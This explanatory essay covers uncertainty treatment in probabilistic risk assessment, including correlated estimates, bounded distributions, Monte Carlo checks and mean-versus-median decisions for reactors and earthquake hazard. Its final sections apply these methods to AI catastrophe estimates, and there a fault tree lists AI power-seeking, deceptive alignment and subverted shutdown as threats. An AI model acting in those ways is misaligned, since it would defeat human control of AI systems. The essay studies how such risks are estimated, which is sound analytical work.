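The NRC's guidance on the subject is *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017). The agency's web page for it, last reviewed or updated in August 2026, lists no later revision. The guidance illustrates the correlation with Apostolakis and Kaplan's data for two motor-operated valves in parallel, a system that fails only if both valves fail to open. Each valve has a mean failure probability of 0.0015. Treating the valves as independent gives a mean probability of 2.3×10⁻⁶ that both fail, while using the same uncertain estimate for both gives 6.0×10⁻⁶, 2.7 times as high. The independent calculation also understates the variance by a factor of about 50. A lognormal with a moderate error factor of about 5 would give the same ratio of means.

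*Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), from the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, gives rules of thumb for when an analyst can ignore the correlation. The rules give the share of total risk that can come from cut sets with shared estimates before the correlation raises the total by 10%. EPRI found these limits empirically, and the table compares them with those from the lognormal formula.

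| Error factor | Two shared events, EPRI | Two shared events, formula | Three shared events, EPRI | Three shared events, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 18% | 3% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 8% | 6% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 2% | 1.6% | much less than 1% | 0.03% |
| 30 | much less than 1% | 0.14% | | |

The analyst can usually ignore the correlation when the error factor is 3, but when it is 30, including the correlation for a pair of shared events that seemed to contribute 1/700 of the risk raises the total by 10%.

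The correlation nevertheless raised the estimated core damage frequency by less than 10% in the several plant models EPRI surveyed. EPRI lists two things that reduce the effect. Plant-specific data let analysts make separate estimates for smaller groups of components, so fewer events share each estimate. Common-cause terms, which cover single causes that disable several components at once, also tend to add more to the risk than the correction for correlation does. In an example by Deng, a two-pump system fails only if both pumps fail within 24 hours. The probability of system failure is 1.9×10⁻⁸ with separate estimates and 5.8×10⁻⁸ with a shared one. With a common-cause term, it is 9.3×10⁻⁶, about 160 times the shared-estimate figure.

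Deng's factor of three is also smaller than a lognormal would give. He used a gamma distribution with shape 1/2, whose 95th percentile is 8.4 times its median. A lognormal with the same ratio would raise the joint mean by a factor of 5.4, so the correction depends on the shape of the tail as well as on the error factor.

EPRI's reassurance applies to a plant's total. EPRI also found that the correlation can be significant for accidents in which several valves rupture together and let reactor coolant escape into connected piping. WASH-1400 gave valve ruptures an error factor of 10, so using the same estimate for two valves multiplies the mean for both rupturing by 7. EPRI warns that the correlation can matter much more when analysts calculate the effect of a plant change, because the change may mainly affect cut sets whose events share an estimate.

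Drouin and colleagues ask analysts to include both the common-cause term and the correlation, since the common-cause term describes what happens to the equipment and the correlation describes what the analyst doesn't know about it. They also expect wider distributions for new reactor designs, which have no operating record and must borrow data from other equipment. Borrowed data are likely to be more uncertain and more widely shared, so the correction should be larger for those designs.

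The correlation can cause a second error before any simulation begins. A plant model may have so many cut sets that programs discard those below a cutoff, such as 10⁻⁹ a year. Suppose an initiating fault occurs once in 100 years and leads to an accident if two valves fail, each with a median probability of 10⁻⁴ and an error factor of 10. If the program treats the two valve estimates as independent, the cut set has a mean frequency of 7×10⁻¹⁰ a year and is dropped. If the valves share one estimate, the correct mean is 5×10⁻⁹ a year, above the cutoff. Sampling the remaining cut sets correctly does not restore the missing one. Drouin and colleagues think this problem may grow as designers build safer reactors, because the total risk will be closer to the cutoff.

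### Probabilities above 1

A lognormal distribution has no upper limit. This is acceptable for a rate, since an accident can happen more than once a year, but not for a failure probability, which cannot exceed 1. If an event has a median probability of 0.01 and an error factor of 100, the 95th percentile is exactly 1, so 5% of the distribution lies above the possible range. The lognormal formula gives a mean of 0.50, and 88% of that mean comes from the impossible values.

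Analysts can handle sampled probabilities above 1 in two simple ways. Capping replaces each of them with 1, which reduces the mean to 11%. Discarding removes them and rescales the rest of the distribution, which reduces the mean to 6.6%. Capping treats the 5% of probability above 1 as certain failure, which then contributes nearly half of the capped mean. This makes sense if the analyst believes the equipment may have a design fault that would make it useless when needed. Discarding is more reasonable if the 5% is only a by-product of fitting a lognormal to a median and an upper bound.

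A low median does not prevent the problem. If fault C in the earlier example were a probability with a median of 0.0001, rather than a yearly rate, 31% of its mean would come from values above 1, even though the chance of such a value is only 0.05%.

The upper tail has even more influence when two components share an estimate, because squaring the failure probability gives its largest values more weight. With a median of 0.001 and an error factor of 30, only 0.04% of the distribution is above 1, but that part supplies about 10% of the mean for one component and about 79% of the mean probability that both fail. Capping the failure probability at 1 before squaring it reduces the mean probability that both fail from 0.0052 to 0.0015. The second component's chance of failing after the first has failed drops from 61% to 19%, which is still high but no longer depends on probabilities above 1.

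The analyst has to cap each input at 1, since capping only the final result leaves most of the error. In the example of six failures with medians of 0.1 and error factors of 10, each input has a 5% chance of exceeding 1. The mean of the product is 360 in a million with no cap, 290 in a million if only the product is capped, and 83 in a million if each input is capped before multiplying. Capping only the product misses many impossible inputs, because an input of 5 can still give an ordinary-looking product if the other five are small.

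For equipment that fails while running, a simpler remedy is to calculate the probability of failure during a time t with the exact expression, 1 − exp(−λt). Programs often approximate this probability as λt, which can exceed 1 when the rate λ is uncertain. The exact expression never exceeds 1 and takes no more effort to compute.

### A bounded alternative to the lognormal

Kelly and colleagues suggest the logistic-normal distribution for failure probabilities. It applies the lognormal idea to the odds of failure, p/(1 − p), which can be any positive number. The logarithm of the odds has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. To sample from it, the analyst draws a normal value x and converts it into a probability:

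p = exp(x) / (1 + exp(x))

The result always lies between 0 and 1. The median is exp(μ)/(1 + exp(μ)), and replacing μ with μ + 1.645σ gives the 95th percentile. The mean has no closed-form formula, so it must be calculated numerically.

When p is small, the odds nearly equal the probability, so the logistic-normal is practically a lognormal. The two distributions diverge as p approaches 1. With a median of 0.01 and a σ of 2.8, which corresponds to an error factor of 100, the 95th percentile is 50% for the logistic-normal and 100% for the lognormal. The next table compares the four methods for this event and for the pair of components that share an estimate with a median of 0.001 and an error factor of 30. In each case, the logistic-normal uses the same median and σ as the lognormal.

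| Method | Mean, single event | Joint mean, shared pair |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, no limit | 50% | 0.52% |
| Lognormal, capped at 1 | 11% | 0.15% |
| Lognormal, values above 1 discarded | 6.6% | 0.11% |
| Logistic-normal | 8.3% | 0.08% |

The three bounded methods agree within a factor of two, and the unbounded lognormal is several times higher. The logistic-normal avoids both an artificial lump of probability at certain failure and a sharp edge at 1, so it is a sensible default for a wide distribution of a probability. It is still an assumption about the tail, because an expert who gives a median of 0.01 and a 95th percentile of 0.5 has not said how the remaining 5% of probability is spread between 0.5 and 1.

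### Running the simulation

The rules for means are enough for a small tree, but a full plant model has too many cut sets and shared estimates to work through by hand. Analysts simulate it instead. Drouin and colleagues set out the main stages of a Monte Carlo run, and wide distributions call for extra care at several of them:

1. Put the mean of every basic event into the tree, produce the cut sets and calculate a point estimate of the top event. Repeat this with a lower cutoff to see whether any discarded cut sets matter.
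2. Group the basic events whose probabilities come from the same data. Pumps of one type belong together if they share a data set, and separately if the analyst estimated them from different ones.
3. In each trial, draw one value for each group and use it for every event in that group. Draw separate values for all other events.
4. Apply the limit of 1 to each sampled probability before multiplying, and count how often it applies.
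5. Calculate the top event from these values, store the result and repeat.
6. Increase the number of trials until the standard error of the mean settles or falls below a target chosen in advance, then repeat the run with a different random seed.

Drouin and colleagues recommend but do not require Latin hypercube sampling. It divides each distribution into as many equally probable slices as there are trials, draws one value from each slice, and pairs the draws from different distributions at random. With 1,000 trials, every run includes a value from the top 0.1% of the distribution, which an ordinary run can miss. But a single draw represents that slice, and its value is usually well below the slice's average. At an error factor of 100, a typical run still gives a mean about a fifth too low. Smith and Koonce advise analysts to worry less about the sampling method than about whether the result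 has converged.

They suggest tracking the mean and the 95th percentile as the number of trials grows, and stopping when both are stable. This works well for moderately wide distributions, but at large error factors a stable mean is weak evidence of convergence, as it is for a single lognormal.

A better test compares the simulated mean with the point estimate from the first stage. If the analyst turns off the grouping and samples every event separately, the two should match, because the mean of a product of independent inputs is the product of their means. With the grouping restored, the mean should rise wherever a cut set contains a shared estimate. In the generator example, the first run should give about 4.1×10⁻⁵ and the second about 9.2×10⁻⁵. Deng notes that simulated means often come out almost the same as the point estimate when analysts sample by event rather than by parameter, an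 option in the program RiskSpectrum. Analysts can mistake that agreement for confirmation when the run has left out the correlation.

Several other signs point to a faulty run:

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The mean equals the point estimate although important cut sets contain shared estimates | The program drew the shared events separately |
| The mean is below the point estimate | Too few trials to reach the upper tail, or frequent capping |
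| The mean changes with the random seed while the median does not | A few large draws supply most of the mean |
| The mean rises when the cutoff is lowered | The program had discarded cut sets that matter |
| Many draws reach the limit of 1 | The error factor is too large for the median, or the lognormal is the wrong shape |

If the last sign appears, the analyst has to decide whether to change the input, because more trials will only estimate the wrong mean more precisely. If 5% of the draws for an event reach the limit, the analyst should ask the expert whether there is really a 1-in-20 chance that the equipment is certain to fail.

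## Choosing between the mean and the median, and testing the result

A simulation gives a distribution for the top event, but a regulator or plant manager usually wants one number to compare with a limit. When the distribution is wide, the median can fall below the limit and the mean above it. In that case, the choice between them determines whether the estimate meets the limit.

### Why the mean gives the chance of an accident

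Suppose an analyst thinks a plant probably has a yearly accident probability of 0.001, but allows a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would raise it to 0.1. The median is 0.001. The mean, which is the chance of an accident next year, is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.011. An insurer covering 1,000 such plants, each with its own independent chance of the flaw, should expect about 11 accidents a year, but premiums calculated from the median would cover only one.

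Expected losses also add up across accidents and plants, while medians generally do not. Reactor studies customarily reported medians when Lewis (1985), in *Medians and Means in Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, pointed out that analysts could not add them across accident sequences to get the frequency of a core melt, or across reactors to get the risk to society. Adding medians causes a substantial error when the uncertainties are large. For example, if ten independent sequences each have a median of 1 in 100,000 a year and an error factor of 10, their medians add up to 1 in 10,000, but the median of the total is about 2 in 10,000 and the mean is 2.7 in 10,000. Lewis also noted that combining the sequences properly reduces the uncertainty, and in this example the total has an error factor of about 3.

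The medians of several estimates add up to the median of their total if the estimates all rise and fall together, as they would if they came from one uncertain number. Even then, the expected number of accidents is the sum of the means.

The median also depends on how an analyst divides uncertainty between chance and ignorance. *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a 1997 National Research Council review of new guidelines for estimating earthquake hazard, compared two ways to model earthquakes in the eastern United States. An analyst can treat them as random events with a steady rate, or as the product of many faults whose positions and stresses nobody knows. Both models give about the same mean hazard, but far more of the uncertainty counts as ignorance in the fault model, which changes the median and every other percentile.

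The hidden flaw shows the same effect. An analyst who treats the flaw as a chance event that affects one plant in ten might report a single probability of 0.011, with no uncertainty and therefore a median of 0.011. A colleague who treats it as an unknown fact about this plant reports a median of 0.001. Both analysts have a mean of 0.011 because they agree about how likely an accident is, even though their medians differ.

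### The dispute over earthquake hazard

A few extreme judgements can control the mean, which is the practical objection to using it. This happened in the mid-1980s, when Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, and EPRI, working for a group of electricity companies, each estimated earthquake hazard at nuclear sites east of the Rocky Mountains. Government geologists had advised that an earthquake like the 1886 one in Charleston, South Carolina, could happen again there or elsewhere along the eastern seaboard.

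For each site, the teams estimated how often the ground would shake harder than a given level. They ranked the sites in about the same order, but Livermore's mean frequencies were consistently higher. The National Research Council panel noted that the means often differed by larger factors than the medians did, because the largest values dominate an arithmetic average.

The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE), which runs its own nuclear sites, had to decide what to do with the two sets of results. DOE's *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992) said the medians appeared to be stable estimates. It also reported a consultant's finding that four of Livermore's earthquake experts had given unrealistically wide ranges, especially for Charleston. One of them gave a range of 20 days to 2,290 years for the average time between earthquakes above magnitude 5.

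An interval of 20 days means 18 such earthquakes a year, which is inconsistent with Charleston's history. As an illustration, if we treat the two ends of the range as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, the median is one earthquake in 11 years and the mean is 17 a year. The consultant concluded that Livermore had not given its experts enough feedback to compare their answers with the historical record.

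In *An Interim Recommendation for DOE Use* (1991), the earthquake engineer C. Allin Cornell set out to use the most dependable and stable information from both studies. The approach DOE adopted started from the median and allowed for uncertainty using only the range between the 15th and 85th percentiles. This excluded the most extreme answers, but also most of what determines the mean of a wide distribution. For a lognormal with an error factor of 30, the values between those percentiles average 1.8 times the median, while the full mean is 8.5 times the median.

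A 1987 review at Livermore traced the gap between the studies to different choices of the smallest earthquake to include, different models of ground shaking, and a correction for local soil that only Livermore had made. That did not explain why competent specialists had chosen such different inputs. Further work at Livermore found that the underlying cause was the way the experts had been questioned. According to the panel, correcting for this reduced the differences between the mean curves from orders of magnitude to small factors. DOE's *Natural Phenomena Hazards Assessment Criteria* (1995) then required designers to use the mean hazard curve, and DOE has since cancelled the 1992 guidelines.

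Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer reopened the argument in 2005, objecting to the mean and preferring that designers choose a percentile of the hazard distribution. One reason to take their objection seriously is that the mean of a lognormal falls at a higher percentile when the distribution is wider. Designers who use the mean therefore apply different degrees of caution at different sites without choosing to.

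McGuire, Cornell and Toro (2005) replied in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* that if a decision needs a single representation of the hazard, the mean is always preferable to a percentile. They argued that the mean agrees with modern interpretations of probability and with the precedents of safety goals and cost-benefit analysis.

McGuire, Cornell and Toro make the better case about what a decision-maker should want, which is the mean, but the Livermore results show that an analyst can still calculate it badly. Switching to the median would have made the two studies look more alike without correcting the experts' answers. The correction took years and depended on having a second study for comparison. An analyst with only the Livermore study could easily have reported its mean without learning that it depended on a handful of implausible ranges. Narrowing the ranges without good reason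 would not solve the problem, because, as Ake of the NRC warns, failing to capture the uncertainty in the inputs can bias the mean.

### What the American regulator compares with its limits

The NRC uses means when it reviews changes that a reactor's owner wants to make to the plant or its procedures. The reviewers' main guidance is *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (Regulatory Guide 1.174), whose current version is Revision 3, issued in January 2018. Under the guide, mean values are appropriate for the initial comparison with the NRC's limits because of how the NRC developed those limits. The means must reflect the uncertainty in the inputs, including the state-of-knowledge correlation unless the owner shows that it does not matter.

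The limits depend on how much the change would raise the core damage frequency, the yearly frequency of accidents that damage the reactor core:

| Increase in mean core damage frequency, per reactor-year | NRC's response |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Normally considers the change without requiring a figure for the plant's total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers the change only if the plant's total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
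| Above 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider the change |

The limits for large early releases of radioactive material are ten times lower.

Suppose the increase is lognormally distributed with a median of 5 in 10 million, which is in the top row whatever the error factor. The mean is 1.3 in a million with an error factor of 10 and 4.2 in a million with an error factor of 30, and both fall in the middle row. With an error factor of 100, the mean is 25 in a million, and the NRC would not normally consider the change.

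The NRC describes its limits as intentionally blurry. Reviewers look harder at a result as it approaches a limit, and they also consider safety margins and backup protection. The NRC expects owners to identify reasonable alternative assumptions that would push the result towards unacceptability. Owners must then recalculate with these alternatives or explain why those do not apply. An alternative counts as reasonable if specialists broadly accept it and its technical basis is at least as sound as that of the original assumption. When the mean comes mostly from the upper tail, the error factor and the tail shape are obvious assumptions to test.

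### Testing a mean before using it

Take an accident with a median rate of 0.001 a year and an error factor of 30. Suppose the owner must install another backup system if the mean rate exceeds 0.01 a year. Suppose also that the accident can happen only when the site loses outside power, which the site's records show happens about once in ten years. An analyst can test the estimate in six steps:

1. Report the median, the mean and the 95th percentile together. They are 0.001, 0.0085 and 0.03. The mean is 15% below the limit and the 95th percentile is three times the limit, which a reader could not learn from the mean alone.

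2. Give the tail share, which is 66% at this error factor. Half the mean comes from rates above 0.072 a year, to which the distribution gives only a 2% chance.

3. Recalculate with error factors of 10 and 100, keeping the median fixed. The mean is 0.0027 with 10 and 0.050 with 100. It reaches the limit at an error factor of 34, and no expert can tell 34 from 30. If the analyst keeps the mean fixed instead, it will pass this test however poor the estimate is.

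4. Change the shape of the tail but keep the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. With a uniform logarithm the mean is 0.0058, and with exponential tails it is infinite.

5. Cut the distribution at a defensible physical limit. Here the accident cannot happen more often than the site loses power, so the analyst replaces every rate above 0.1 a year with 0.1. The mean falls to 0.0061. Discarding those rates instead gives 0.0048.

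6. Compare each result with the decision limit of 0.01.

| Assumption | Mean without a physical limit | Mean with rates capped at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, error factor 10 | 0.0027 | 0.0026 |
| Lognormal, error factor 30 | 0.0085 | 0.0061 |
| Lognormal, error factor 100 | **0.050** | **0.011** |
| Uniform logarithm, error factor 30 | 0.0058 | 0.0058 |
| Exponential tails, error factor 30 | **infinite** | 0.0060 |

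The figures in bold exceed the limit. Without the cap, the decision depends on both the error factor and the tail shape. Applying the cap gives the three shapes almost the same mean at an error factor of 30, so the analyst no longer needs to choose among them. The cap can be approximate. If power losses happened twice as often as the records suggest, the lognormal mean would rise only from 0.0061 to 0.0069.

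The cap has to come from evidence about the plant, because an analyst who picks it to bring the mean below the limit has decided the result in advance. A cap at 1 would be easier to defend for almost any accident, but here it would leave the exponential-tailed mean at 0.014, above the limit.

### When the decision changes

The error factor of 100 still gives a mean above the limit, so the analyst should find the error factor at which the decision changes. With the cap in place, the lognormal mean reaches 0.01 at an error factor of about 75, which puts the 95th percentile at 0.075 a year. The site loses power about once in ten years, so at that rate three in four power losses would end in an accident. The analyst can ask the engineers whether they see a 1-in-20 chance that the plant is that fragile. They can judge that from their knowledge of the backup equipment, but few could say whether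 30 or 100 is the better error factor.

Operating records may also settle the matter. After ten years without an accident, all five uncapped means in the table fall to 0.006 or less. The analyst can use the record only if the experts did not already consider it in their estimates; otherwise it counts twice.

If the decision still depends on the assumptions, the analyst should report that. For example, the report could state that the mean lies between 0.003 and 0.011 a year for error factors from 10 to 100, and exceeds the limit only if the error factor is above about 75. The analyst can add the probability that the true rate exceeds the limit, which is 5% at an error factor of 10, 13% at 30 and 21% at 100. This probability is much less sensitive to the error factor than the uncapped mean, which rises nineteenfold over the same range. But it does not reflect how far the rate might exceed the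 limit, so it cannot replace the mean when the size of the losses matters.

The National Research Council panel, drawing on work by Daniele Veneziano, noted that the choice also depends on whether the estimate is likely to change. If little new information is likely during a facility's life, the present mean is enough. If the estimate may change, the owner should allow for that now, because a rise above a regulatory limit could force an expensive rebuilding, while a fall would save little. The panel suggested showing decision-makers the mean implied by each expert's views, as a rough guide to how far the estimate might move. At Livermore, this would have shown which experts were responsible for the high averages.

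### Methods that do not need a full distribution

An analyst can calculate limits on the mean from the percentiles and the cap, without assuming a shape for the distribution. In the example, half the probability lies below 0.001, 45% lies between 0.001 and 0.03, and 5% lies between 0.03 and the cap of 0.1. Placing each block of probability at its lowest possible value gives a mean of 0.002, and placing each at its highest gives 0.019. Any distribution with these percentiles and this cap has a mean between the two. If the expert also puts the 80th percentile at 0.006, the range narrows to between 0.003 and 0.012, which still includes the decision limit.

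In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) goes further and questions whether experts should be asked only for a probability. Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that the uncertainty in forecasts of AI catastrophe comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance, and that a single probability doesn't show how much of each is involved.

He takes two terms from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics that lets some of the weight stay unassigned. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. For example, suppose you have seen three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden. Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because one face certainly has a star. Plausibility is 4/6, because all three hidden faces might have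 stars too. Someone asked for a probability might say 1/3, the share of stars among the visible faces.

Lohn represents an expert's view with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. To get these numbers, he would ask the usual question about probability, and also how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

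In Lohn's example, a probability of 0.25 could come from an expert who is 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain that it won't happen. It could also come from an expert with almost no evidence either way, who assigns 0.001 to certainty for, 0.003 to certainty against and 0.996 to ignorance. Lohn's formula gives 0.25 in both cases because it divides certainty for by the sum of certainty for and against, which leaves out ignorance. If the analyst instead split the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, the second expert's probability would be about 0.5. Turning the three numbers into a probability therefore requires an assumption, much as turning a median and a 95th percentile into a mean does.

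Combining experts causes a similar difficulty. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe:

| What the rest of each expert's weight represents | Rule for combining | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either rule | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's rule | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's rule | 0.03 | 0.32 |

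Dempster's rule removes the conflict between the experts and rescales what is left, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. For experts who have read the same evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which is related to the geometric mean used in the NRC's pipe-break study. He calls it an important shortcoming that the methods give different answers, and he accepts that experts may be less accurate with these measures than with probabilities, which they have practised more.

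His two questions are still worth asking in an ordinary risk study. Suppose an engineer in the power-loss example finds 5% support for a rate above 0.01 a year and 70% support for a lower rate, and cannot assign the remaining 25%. Belief that the rate exceeds 0.01 is then 0.05, and Plausibility is 0.30. The lognormal's single figure of 13% lies between them but doesn't show that a quarter of the weight has no evidence behind it. Knowing this would help an owner decide whether to commission more tests, but comparing the cost of a backup system with expected losses would still require a mean, or at least limits on one.

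## Checking AI catastrophe estimates for dependence on the tail

Published estimates of AI catastrophe do not all use lognormal distributions, and some use no standard curve, so an analyst often cannot calculate the tail's share of the mean from an error factor. The analyst can still ask, as with a reactor study, which inputs the estimate uses, how it combines them, and which average it reports as the headline figure. The choice of average alone can change that figure by a factor of six.

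### A chain of six steps and a headline of 1.6%

In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-making body, offered prizes for essays that changed its views on AI. Its central estimate was a 15% chance of catastrophe if someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It said a figure below 3% would make it change direction. One entry, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, gave 1.6%.

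The essay borrows its structure from a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, who split the path to catastrophe into six steps and multiplied their probabilities. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith's inputs gave about 5% by 2070, and he later raised the estimate to about 10%. To match the Future Fund's question, the essay takes its inputs from its own survey of 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. In the table, an "aligned" system pursues the goals its developers intend.

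| Step, given the steps before it | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI receives inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until it disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% |
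| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| Product | 18.7% |

The author then allowed for disagreement among the respondents, using a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had applied to the number of alien civilisations. In each of 5,000 trials, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers.

A low answer at any step lowers the product, and no later answer can raise it again. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product at 1.3%. Just over half the trials gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% of them gave a risk of 50% or more. The author concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world and that people who worry about AI overestimate the danger.

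The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, which are p/(1 − p) for an event with probability p. It is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the odds across the trials and converting the result back into a probability. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities in the same 5,000 trials is 9.65%.

Most of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from changing the average, although the essay attributes it to taking uncertainty into account. The simulation draws the six answers independently, so the mean of their product is the product of their means, as at an AND gate. In reply to a reader, the author multiplied the arithmetic means of the six columns and got 9.74%, almost the same as the simulation's arithmetic mean. Disagreement about the steps therefore had no effect on the arithmetic mean. The 18.7% is higher only because the author averaged the answers to each question by their odds. Most answers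 were above 50%, and this method gives extra weight to answers close to 100%.

The arithmetic mean depends on the upper tail. The 5% of trials with a risk of at least 50% contribute 2.5 to 5 of its 9.65 percentage points, or 26% to 52%. This is similar to a lognormal with an error factor of 10, where the top 5% contributes 40% of the mean. About half of the trials have a risk below 3%, and together they contribute at most 1.5 points.

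### Why readers objected

Several readers argued that the chance of a one-off event is the arithmetic mean, for the same reason that the mean gives the chance of an accident at a plant with a possible hidden flaw. One pointed out that 7.6% of the trials had a risk above 35%. Those trials alone imply a chance of catastrophe of at least 2.7%, which is more than the headline estimate.

Another reader gave an example with two coins. The first is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you don't know which. You win if both land heads, so your chance is either 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean is 25%, and the geometric mean of the odds is about 9%. Suppose you get $80 if you win and lose $20 if you don't. On average, the bet gains $5 if your chance is 25% and loses about $11 if it is 9%. Anyone who played it many times with new pairs of coins would make money, so 25% is the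 right figure.

The author replied that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean and cared more about the distribution than any single number. The geometric mean of the odds has a good record in forecasting research for pooling forecasts from equally well-informed experts. But Jaime Sevilla, who usually recommends it, advises using the arithmetic mean to combine models whose assumptions exclude one another. The simulated trials are closer to such models, since each trial represents a different possible world and only one can be ours.

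The geometric mean has a similar problem with the lower tail. If 90 trials out of 100 give a risk of 10% and the other ten give one in a million, the arithmetic mean is 9% and the geometric mean of the odds is 3.4%. The ten low trials contain almost no information about how a catastrophe could happen, yet they cut the geometric mean by more than half. When a reader asked about removing the most extreme answers, the author dropped the lowest and highest tenth of the answers to each question, and the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Before the simulation, he had replaced every answer of 0% with 1%, because the odds of a zero have no logarithm. The headline estimate therefore depended heavily on a few very low answers and on how he recorded the zeros.

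Another objection was to mixing different people's answers at random. If Aida gives 10% for each of the six steps and Bjorn gives 99%, Aida's overall risk is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%. If each is equally likely to be right, the overall risk is 47%. Drawing each step's answer from one or the other at random gives a mean of only 2.6%, because hardly any trials take all six answers from Bjorn. Likewise, when two pumps share an uncertain failure estimate, treating it as two independent estimates lowers the mean probability that both fail.

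The author tested this by multiplying each respondent's own six answers:

| Average | Answers mixed at random | Each person's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Arithmetic mean | 9.65% | 17.3% |

He estimated that mixing had lowered his result by about half, and did not think this invalidated an approach that dealt in orders of magnitude. But the effects of the two choices compound, and keeping each person's answers together while using the arithmetic mean gives a figure about 11 times the headline estimate. A few respondents skipped questions, so the columns do not match exactly.

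Other readers questioned the chain itself. A model that requires six things to go wrong tends to give low results, especially if respondents avoid answers near 100% because they seem overconfident. Nate Soares has argued for treating catastrophe as the default and listing the things that must go right. The author agreed that the structure deserved its own study and wrote a second essay on it. In that essay, he fixed the probabilities at their means, which gave a risk of 9.8%. Adding a race between catastrophe and a solution to alignment lowered the risk to 6.7%.

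His strongest reply was that the mean can leave out information that matters for decisions. Suppose your house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year, and you learn that a bad electrician wired some of the houses in the area. Those houses have a 50% yearly chance of fire and the others have 1%. You should find out who wired yours before doing anything else, which the mean alone would not suggest. The reply is right, but the survey asked each person for a single number. Someone certain that survival depends on a coin toss and someone torn between 1% and 99% would both answer 50%. The spread of answers shows how much people disagree, which may be quite different from the spread of risks that further research could uncover.

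### A fault tree with a narrow interval

A June 2026 preprint, not yet peer reviewed, comes closer to reactor practice. It uses a fault tree whose top event is humans losing control of advanced AI by 2070. Each of six threats can lead to the top event if its two or three barriers, such as containment or emergency shutdown, all fail. The probability of each path is the threat's probability multiplied by the failure probabilities of its barriers, and the total is the sum of the six paths.

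Every input has a triangular distribution. The probability curve rises in a straight line from a lowest value to a most likely one, then falls in a straight line to a highest value, and values outside that range have zero probability. The three values come from the literature, though in many cases they were inferred because the sources gave no direct figure. A simulation of 1,000 trials, with every input drawn independently, gave a median of 12.8% and a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. The mean is also about 12.8%, so using it instead of the median makes little difference here.

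We can reproduce the median by hand. The table uses the median of each threat's triangle and the central values for the barriers.

| Threat | Range | Median | Chance that all its barriers fail | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement | 10–20% | 15.0% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 12–25% | 18.3% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| Deceptive alignment | 15–30% | 21.3% | 13.5% | 2.9% |
| Values that nobody can correct | 8–18% | 12.5% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
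| Subverted shutdown | 10–20% | 14.5% | 15.6% | 2.3% |
| Malicious misuse | 5–15% | 10.0% | 24.8% | 2.5% |
| Total | | | | 12.8% |

The narrow interval mostly reflects the narrow input ranges, though the paper presents it as a sign of consistency and robustness. The 95th percentile of each threat's distribution is only 1.2 to 1.3 times its median. WASH-1400 gave an error factor of 3 to a pump failing to start, which engineers had seen many times. It would be surprising if anyone knew the probability of deceptive AI by 2070 more precisely than that.

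If each threat probability keeps its median but has a lognormal distribution with an error factor of 3, its mean is 1.25 times its median. The barriers' central values are also their means, so every path grows by the same factor and the mean risk rises from 12.8% to 16%. With an error factor of 10, the multiplier is 2.66 and the mean risk is 34%. Part of that 34% comes from threat probabilities above 1, and capping them at 1 reduces the mean risk to about 24%.

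The interval depends even more on whether the threats are independent. Independent errors partly cancel, as they do at any OR gate. But if one common factor with an error factor of 3 multiplies all six threats, the 90% interval runs from about 4.3% to 38.4%, which is 12.8% divided and multiplied by 3.

| Distribution of the threat probabilities | Mean | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Triangular, independent (the preprint) | 12.8% | 11.3–14.4% |
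| Lognormal, error factor 3, independent | 16% | about 9–25% |
| Lognormal, error factor 3, one shared factor | 16% | about 4–38% |
| Lognormal, error factor 10, no cap | 34% | |
| Lognormal, error factor 10, each threat capped at 1 | 24% | |

The shared factor seems more realistic. The preprint's ranges for different threats come from the same few reports and surveys, and anyone who underestimates how capable future AI will be is likely to underestimate several threats together. A sensitivity test in the preprint indicates how much this matters. Moving all six threats from the bottom of their ranges to the top raised the result from 8.2% to 17.9%, and both figures are well outside the 90% interval.

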